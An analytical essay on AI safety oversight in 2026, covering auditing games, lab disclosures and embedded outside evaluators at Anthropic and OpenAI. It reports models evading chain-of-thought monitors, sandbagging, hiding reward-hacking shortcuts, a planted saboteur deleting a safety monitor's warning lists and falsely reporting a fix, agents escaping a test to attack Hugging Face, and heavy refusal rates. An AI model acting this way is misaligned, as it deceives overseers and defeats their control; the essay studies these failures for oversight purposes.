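Some of the evidence was reassuring. OpenAI had built a test, based on the Hugging Face attack, that gave a model the chance to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in public products, attempted this in 56% of tests in a setting that imitated the original one, while Astra never did. How reassuring this is depends on how many tests there were and whether the model recognised them as tests. If there had been 100, for example, a model that misbehaved 3% of the time would still have had about a 5% chance of passing them all. Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the system card to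 say that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

However, Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Many of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra had more control over this text than the earlier model and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra behaved better than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests, and for OpenAI to release it, someone had to decide that this was an acceptable tradeoff.

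Under the framework, that person should have been Altman or someone he designated, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September attribute every decision to "we" and don't mention the group, so readers cannot tell whether it wanted a longer or shorter delay.

### The shelved model

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026), which drew on the Wall Street Journal. Jain publicly explained the decision, saying that the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what users had asked (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*,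 2026).

Jain told the Journal (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*) that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or had not done, and more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission. It sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also better than earlier models at finishing difficult work without help, which makes both faults more serious because people check an assistant less when it usually succeeds.

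Two months after OpenAI put safety under research, a finished and more capable model failed its alignment tests and the company cancelled the launch. This is the best evidence in favour of the merged structure, because critics had predicted that a safety team in this position would struggle to block a product. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had also introduced alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it widely, so the testers may have had a fixed standard to cite. OpenAI has not published that standard.

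OpenAI might have made the same decision under a different structure. A model that misreports its own work is a bad product, and a business customer would object to it as strongly as a safety researcher. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and politicians were asking about rogue agents, so a second incident would have been unusually damaging. It also had better models on the way, and giving up a model is easier when its replacement is only weeks away. Mowshowitz noted in November that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had already come out.

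Researchers found the faults and Jain spoke for the company, but the reports do not establish whether she made the decision, recommended it or only announced it. If she made it, a safety leader under the head of research has real power. If Altman made it, he listened this time but could choose differently next time.

The order of events also doesn't show whether integration made OpenAI more cautious. OpenAI merged its teams in July, slowed Astra in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but the attack on Hugging Face also came before the slowdown, and it alone could have made the company more careful under any arrangement. A separate safety department might have stopped the same model, or kept the first Astra back for longer. What the public hears is also biased, because a company announces the launches it cancels for safety reasons but has little reason to announce the warnings it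 considered and rejected.

OpenAI probably has records that could help outsiders compare the two arrangements. The *Preparedness Framework* commits it to documenting the reports the Safety Advisory Group receives and the group's decisions and reasoning. Outsiders could begin the comparison if the company published how often leadership rejected the group's advice, or went ahead without it, before and after July 2026.

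## Experiments and disclosures that show what access to training reveals

The histories of Anthropic and OpenAI do not show how many dangerous faults their reviewers missed, because nobody has a full list of the faults in a real model. In experiments called auditing games, researchers avoid this problem by deliberately giving a model a fault and asking people who do not know what it is to find it. These games are the most direct test of the strongest premise in the case for insiders, that only people who know or can inspect a model's training will find some of its faults.

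### A model with a hidden objective

Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues described an influential early auditing game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to give the answers it predicted RLHF reward models would score highly, even if those answers were worse for the user.

The researchers first continued the model's pretraining on invented documents about mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these mistakes but not others. It began to exploit the others too, which it had encountered only in the documents. This suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a set of habits. The researchers also trained it not to admit to this aim when asked.

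Four teams investigated the model for about three days without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts and read the replies. Only the three teams with fuller access found the hidden objective.

The successful teams combined sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret, with searches of the training data for related text. They also prompted the model in unusual ways, such as having it write the user's side of a conversation, where it might mention things it had learned to keep out of its own replies.

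This result is better evidence for the value of access than for the value of being an insider. None of the winners had trained the model, yet they worked out what its trainers already knew. But they were skilled AI researchers, so the game doesn't show that a lawyer or a civil servant with the same files would have done as well.

Four teams is also a small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance of it being the team without access. The fault was also unusually easy to trace because the trainers had written documents about it, which wouldn't exist if a lab had given a model a bad objective by accident.

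### Later auditing games

People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that played the same game repeatedly and found the objective in 13% of attempts. The agent tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Tools for examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to finding the objective, which fits the human result. But the researchers also used this game to develop the agent, so its success rates may not carry over to other models.

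A larger experiment gave less support to the idea that auditors need to look inside a model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, had an AI agent examine 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. The agent made 16 attempts for each combination of model and tools, and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right. It always had ordinary chat access, and the researchers measured how much various extra tools helped. These are some of the results:

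| Tool added to ordinary chat | Looks inside the model? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity to make it more honest | Yes | 22.3% |
| Reading conversations from an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with help from a second model | No | 51.6% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with help from a second model | No | 53.2% |
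| Having the model continue plain text, with help from a second model | No | 58.0% |

The three best tools did not look inside the model, but they needed more access than a chat window gives, so a company could still prevent outsiders from using them. The agent also never had the training data, so the experiment did not test one of the most useful kinds of access in the first game.

Success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. The tools' average success rate was 51.3% on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, which had learned the behaviour from examples and had stronger training against confessing, the average was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor who finds nothing therefore needs to know how the developers trained the model to judge how reassuring the result is. The developers can supply this information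 without doing the audit themselves.

Being an insider could make one planted behaviour harder to detect. Some models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treated everyone else normally, so employees who tested such a model under their own names would have received only praise and had nothing to compare it with. The agent rarely found this behaviour through ordinary chat, and tools for inspecting the model's internals didn't help. But when the agent made the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the agent identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 attempts on models with the milder training against confessing.

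Sheshadri and colleagues also found that the agent often had relevant evidence but failed to interpret it. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder revealed internal patterns related to the format of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Someone who had watched models learn to cheat during training might have recognised the clue. However, the agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer models have surpassed, so its failures may be weak evidence of what an auditor could do now.

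Other games included healthy models, so the auditors could also make false accusations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) studied sandbagging, in which models hide their abilities during tests. Auditors at the UK AI Security Institute had to decide which of five models were sandbagging. In 160 working hours, they caught one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other and wrongly accused all three healthy ones.

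The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and judged two of the five correctly. Guessing would have produced 2.5 correct answers on average. Even so, training was the most useful method they tried. Training on a single correct example restored a sandbagging model's full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, which made the two kinds hard to tell apart. ARC could not retrain GPT-4 when it tested the model.

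The people who trained the five models knew the answers only because they had planted the fault. If a model accidentally learned to hide its abilities, its developers would start in much the same position as these auditors.

An audit at Anthropic went much better, but the fault was easier to detect. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) prepared five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and trained three of them to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor was Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in the company's real pre-release audits. He did not know which models were the saboteurs but classified all five models correctly within two hours. Random guessing would do that about 3% of the time.

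Bowman worked from about 2,100 test conversations and a summary, both produced by an automated agent. On its own, the agent clearly flagged only one of the three saboteurs, because it lost the evidence against the other two when it combined the results. Bowman found this evidence by reading the conversations the agent had scored as most worrying. In one conversation from the experiment, a saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing. It deleted the monitor's lists of warning signs, so that the monitor would no longer detect anything, and reported that it had fixed the problem.

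This shows that human judgement added something to the automated audit, but not whether Bowman's experience was the reason, since no outsider read the same conversations. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they were doing. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that future games use subtler saboteurs that can recognise a test.

### Google's mistaken penalty

In auditing games, somebody always knows what the fault is, but in October 2026 Google disclosed a fault that it had caused by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem.

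Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details in a passage quoted on LessWrong in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). To estimate the effect of training on a model's reasoning, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the mistake, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at roughly the same rate, which suggests that the penalty was responsible.

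If the model took 100 shortcuts on a set of tasks at the start of the run, and shortcuts increased by 26%, as the signs of them did, it would take 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts would rise from about 11 to about 46, while those it mentioned would fall only from about 89 to about 80. The much larger fall in suspicious words would therefore give a misleading picture of the model's behaviour.

Someone who tested only the finished model would probably have taken this for an improvement. If they had counted the passages in its reasoning that mentioned cheating, they would have found far fewer than in an earlier model. Someone with saved checkpoints could have seen these mentions disappear while the shortcuts continued, and someone with the training code could have found the cause.

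However, an outside tester could have found the problem by checking the solutions as well as the reasoning. The tester would have needed earlier results for comparison and a good idea of what shortcuts look like, but no knowledge of the training. The tester would have missed the cause, which developers need to know to avoid repeating the mistake in a larger run. Outsiders would also never have heard of this run if Google had kept it private.

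Cheng gave another example, in which better access might not have helped. Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, turned out to be unusually good at controlling what its written reasoning shows. People did not know this when Google released the model, because the test that measures this ability did not exist yet. Google's staff could have run such a test at any time, but someone had to think of it first.

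### Training errors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic disclosed two training errors in its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4. Early versions of the model were too willing to follow harmful instructions from a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. Some early versions also took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's research, because transcripts from that research had ended up in the pretraining data.

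Testers could observe both kinds of behaviour without knowing the causes. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator with access to an early version of the model, found so much deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version. But only someone with access to Anthropic's training data could trace the faults to a missing set of examples or a stray set of transcripts.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them so readily that the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before the launch, some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the formal tests and user trials looked good, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, so it went ahead.

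This case supports part of the argument for insiders, because experienced testers noticed a fault that the formal tests had missed. But OpenAI launched anyway, and ordinary users soon found the fault without any access to the training. Giving more weight to the warnings it already had would have helped OpenAI more than knowing more about the training.

### Safety work during pretraining

These errors began in training, so it makes sense to have safety researchers present during it. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Pretraining Safety* describes such a role. The researcher looks for unsafe behaviour in models early in training, and tries to predict and reduce risks without waiting for a full-scale run. They also choose training data that makes later alignment easier, and experiment with model designs that give developers more control over what a model can do.

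OpenAI wants candidates with experience developing or scaling up pretraining, and does not list safety research as desirable experience. The team's goal is to build "safer, more capable base models", so the job combines safety and capability research. The same researcher may change how a model learns and design the tests of whether the change made it safer. That researcher would lack what IEEE calls technical independence when judging the result. The job also comes with equity in OpenAI.

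Some safety methods require control over pretraining. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* summarises work that confines dangerous knowledge to some of a model's parameters, so that developers can easily remove it after training. In an ordinary model, such knowledge may be mixed with harmless knowledge across many parameters, which makes it harder to remove cleanly. A reviewer with only the finished model could test whether the removal had worked, but could not have confined the knowledge during pretraining.

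Researchers outside frontier labs can also control pretraining. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a nonprofit, and the UK AI Security Institute trained models from scratch on text they had filtered to remove material about biological threats. The models knew less about the subject and were hard to retrain in it, and their other abilities did not noticeably suffer. The models had about seven billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so frontier labs would still have to test whether the method works at their scale.

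Both projects are good evidence that safety researchers can make useful changes during pretraining. They are weaker evidence for the premise about finding faults, because no researcher in either project noticed, during a frontier run, a dangerous fault that a later tester would have missed. The errors that Google and Anthropic disclosed are closer to such a case, since their staff used training records to explain what had gone wrong.

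### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tried having expert builders review models they had not built. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*. To allow the tests, both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models, and they published their findings that August.

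The testers were reviewing a rival's model, so they had a commercial reason to be harsh. They also had a reason to be polite, because the rival was about to publish a report on their own company's models.

Neither company simply favoured its own models. OpenAI (2025) reported that the Claude models were the best of those it tested at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust of OpenAI's models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, for instance by explaining in detail how to make drugs. None of either company's models appeared seriously misaligned.

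Testers could judge some results differently depending on what they valued. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. This helped them avoid false statements but made them less useful, and OpenAI recommended that Anthropic give the refusals attention. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made up more answers. Someone who had spent years making models helpful might consider the refusals the more serious problem, while a doctor looking for reliable information might prefer a refusal to a made-up answer.

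Despite their experience of building frontier models, OpenAI's staff also found it difficult to test unfamiliar ones fairly. Some of the attack prompts they tried on Claude had come from probing particular OpenAI models. Such prompts may fail on a model with different weaknesses, so Claude's good scores did not show that it was harder to manipulate in general. In one set of jailbreak tests, Claude also looked worse than o3 until OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. The company acknowledged that differences in access and its "deep familiarity" with its own models made exact comparisons difficult.

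The exchange still gave each company some new ideas. OpenAI found Anthropic's test scenarios about whistleblowing and bizarre behaviour useful because they went beyond its usual priorities. But the two companies could share blind spots, since Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and both companies train their models in similar ways. Anthropic's researchers warned that the science of testing alignment was "far from mature", eWeek reported.

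Both companies tested models that were already public, so neither review could delay a release, and OpenAI had launched GPT-5 by the time the reports came out. OpenAI tested the Claude models only through a public interface and could not see how Anthropic had trained them, so it would have had no direct way to discover a mistake like Google's penalty. Finding one might require searching a competitor's training data and checkpoints, which few labs would allow because these could reveal how they make their models more capable.

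## Outside evaluators placed inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Labs have less reason to hide their training data from an organisation that does not build models. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to let such organisations send staff to work inside the company. These embedded evaluators are meant to learn much of what insiders know while answering to an outside employer.

### Tests shortly before release

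Until then, outside evaluators had mostly tested finished or nearly finished models under confidentiality agreements. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, OpenAI provided remote access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one without its usual guardrails. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI answered some questions about risk.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended mostly on what METR did with the cheating:

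| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tests to measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research. Although METR is an independent evaluator, it based this conclusion, one of its most important, partly on OpenAI's own benchmark scores, which the company had shared.

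METR found some of the model's bad behaviour reassuring because it was so obvious. People noticed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour, which suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR warned that a successor that seemed better behaved might only have learned to avoid detection, and said that a traditional pre-release evaluation could not rule this out because doing so would require deep access to internal systems.

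It also counted OpenAI's extensive monitoring of models inside the company as a good sign. But remote access to a model gave METR no way to look for gaps in that monitoring, such as the unmonitored test from which agents using GPT-5.6 Sol escaped to attack Hugging Face.

METR said in a note on its independence that OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve its post. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR did not change any conclusions because of the review. However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". In IEEE's terms, METR lacked managerial independence because it could not report all its findings without the developer's permission.

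METR had already piloted a deeper kind of review with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies let METR test internal models and examine non-public evidence about whether AI agents could deliberately cause harm inside a company. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then decide what non-public evidence to approve.

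Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues against testing only the final version of a model. A model may do its worst damage inside the company, long before release, for instance by interfering with the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures that an evaluator cannot learn about by sending prompts, such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual.

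### The September pledges

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic would embed outside evaluators. Under the plan described in Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch models develop during training, follow the company's decisions and talk directly to staff. They could also check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments.

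On 12 September, Sam Altman praised a rival's plan, calling "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea", according to the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch and two colleagues, 2026). NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Altman also vowed to provide such access.

Later that month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. One of its four commitments was to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that nobody could enforce it in court.

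In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that OpenAI later presented its programme as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thought the programme plausibly met the accord but fell short of the pledge. He also gave OpenAI credit for choosing credible partners when nobody was forcing it to act.

### What each company agreed to

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, was also working with SecureBio, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

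According to the October statement, Anthropic looks for evaluators who are experts in assessing frontier models and understand how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its trainers' aims. It also looks for independence, which rules out holding equity in the company under review or depending on it financially.

OpenAI named four partners in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. Apollo Research will examine whether models try to undermine their developers' control. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and has preliminarily agreed to test the company's monitors again. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs.

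The terms in the table vary between partners and come mainly from the companies' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds details about METR's team at Anthropic.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
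| Number of people | Six from METR | Six from Apollo |
| Systems | METR can use internal tools on company equipment | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring records, depending on the project |
| Conversations with staff | METR held about 15 interviews for its November assessment | Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with staff who lack prior approval |
| Payment | None to METR, which gets free use of models; Anthropic pays Accenture | None to Transluce; OpenAI covers its computing costs |
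| Conflicts of interest | Evaluators should hold no equity in Anthropic | OpenAI can screen Transluce's staff for conflicts |
| Duration | 11 weeks for METR's November assessment | Six weeks for Transluce, four months for Apollo |
| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information; Transluce cannot publish results on internal-only models |
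| Route to people who can act | METR publishes its assessments | Apollo and Transluce publish reports; Transluce also sends its full findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee |

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. This gives METR more independence than it had in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation. Apollo has a similar protection, since OpenAI cannot request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

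Transluce's arrangement gives it a clearer route to the board than METR gets from its public reports. If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, on which Paul Christiano sits. The committee will also see the results on unreleased models that the public cannot see. But Transluce can only inform the committee, which would still have to decide whether to delay a model.

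OpenAI's protocols also include "responsible disclosure periods". These would need a fixed end, like Project Zero's deadline, to stop a company from delaying disclosure indefinitely.

### Whom the evaluators can talk to

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations in OpenAI's programme seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She also complained that none could read the company's Slack messages. In her view, employees help evaluators by telling them what they have missed.

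Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the records, it can publish the finding. If there are no records and OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but the public may never learn what the engineer said.

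There is a reasonable case for checking such claims, because an engineer can be mistaken or have a grudge. The pre-approval rule is harder to defend, because an employee with bad news about a manager may not want the company to know they approached an evaluator. The rule has a similar effect to Merck's employee sitting in on the Vioxx monitoring board's meetings.

OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

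Anthropic had also acknowledged the lack of standards in September, so that lack alone does not explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. It calls the pilot a first step and plans a more complete assessment with OpenAI in early 2027.

### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

METR's work at Anthropic has already produced a substantial report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research.

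METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, the computing power used for training, the number of employees and their use of AI. Most of the details here come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

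METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment held this view.

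One of the main pieces of evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look too fast, or that other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks than Anthropic does. Greater access to Anthropic may not show which explanation is right, because the second partly concerns what its competitors do.

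METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this judgement substantially uncertain too. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have raised the rate to only about 1.2 times its earlier level. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

### What the public could not see

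METR's access also exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, where, according to Brinsa, the central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall speed-up exceeded two.

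METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than the public statement's "less than two", which was consistent with the company's best estimate but didn't show how close that estimate was to two. Anthropic's researchers already knew this, so METR contributed mainly by being free to tell other people.

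That freedom was limited because Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk and tell readers when a finding depended heavily on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

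Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because details of how a lab speeds up its research would be valuable to rivals and might accelerate the race. But the company would have the same reason to redact embarrassing evidence. Readers also cannot easily judge METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible meanings, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to put it together.

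Public coverage did not always convey the uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the result as Anthropic developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, omitting the wide range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gave the range but drew a more dramatic conclusion, writing that a naive extrapolation put AI less than a year away from fully improving itself.

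Mowshowitz also reported that METR had seen no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Governments would have good reason to want the evidence for this claim. A regulator could read the complete report under its own confidentiality rules, much as the FDA reads trial data that companies do not publish. The public would then have to trust two organisations, but they would be less likely to share the same interests.

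### Advice from GovAI and Apollo Research

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026, identifies seven questions that an agreement has to answer: what the assessment covers, how evaluators gather information, how long they stay, when they work, what the terms of engagement are, what they may disclose and how they escalate a concern. GovAI also argues that having evaluators work inside a lab can be more secure than sending sensitive material to outsiders.

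GovAI recommends that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce instead have fixed terms, although GovAI also urged companies to start immediately and described its proposals as a starting point. Continuity matters because a company can make an important mistake in any training run. An evaluator who stays for six weeks would catch an error like Google's misapplied penalty only if it happened in a run they examined.

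GovAI wants assessments to cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls and permissions that limit those agents, and model alignment. OpenAI's announced projects deal mainly with monitoring and alignment. None focuses on permissions, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face had first escaped from a test environment.

Apollo Research has made a more technical proposal, which it calls a training-run assessment. Outsiders would examine the whole post-training process behind a model: saved checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, the rewards it received and the examples it learned from. They would also examine how the developer responded to warning signs, so that they could judge the company's decisions as well as the model.

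Outsiders need these records to interpret a test that finds nothing and to trace a fault to its cause. Apollo intends to run these assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading labs to adopt them. But its argument does not depend on Apollo doing the work, and a government institute could use the same method.

Apollo also argues for "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly what limited an assessment. OpenAI accepted this for Apollo's pilot. Transluce will likewise report what access it requested and whether OpenAI agreed. If an evaluator finds nothing, readers can then tell whether it searched the relevant records or never saw them.

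### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

An embedded evaluator needs employees who can tell it where to look. Around the start of October, about two days after its president signed the White House accord, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them were safety researchers who had worked with outsiders on the Hugging Face investigation. Forlini (2026) describes the dispute in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*.

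Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had asked METR for an independent audit of the incident, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". After they published a letter on 8 October, the company responded that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies, as CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports. OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not say what the specific violations were or connect the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

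Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni, another former employee, said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

Wang said that OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked. According to Koch, Wang said she had opened an email by accident and reported it within minutes. The three also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of GPT-6 Astra to *The Information*, a technology news site, and said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond their jobs.

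The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A company investigating a break-in legitimately needs to control sensitive information, and privacy or legal concerns may limit what it can say about former employees. But OpenAI has asked people to accept its conclusion without seeing the evidence. A written list of what Korbak could share with METR, agreed in advance, would make at least his case much easier to judge.

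The dismissals could discourage other employees from speaking up even if OpenAI had good reasons for them. The three wrote that colleagues had become afraid to do so. They also worried that OpenAI would use their case to end its work with METR or limit what auditors could see. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the partners it announced in November. The restrictions on conversations with staff are consistent with the worry about limits on auditors, but OpenAI may have planned them before the dispute.

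### Remaining threats to independence

Evaluators still depend on the labs for access. Transluce will write its first report while the details of its larger 2027 assessment are unsettled, which gives it a reason to avoid offending OpenAI. METR is in a stronger position because it works with several labs and could continue if one excluded it. In this way it resembles the FDA advisers with ties to several competing companies, who showed no clear bias towards the sponsor.

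Labs and evaluators also recruit from the same small group of people. Christiano has worked at both, and evaluators who can investigate frontier models are attractive hires for the companies that build them. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A long enough ban on moving to the company under review would weaken the kind of incentive that Merck's contract created for the chair of its monitoring board. Apollo Research excludes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the organisation being evaluated, but this rule covers shares, not hopes of a future job.

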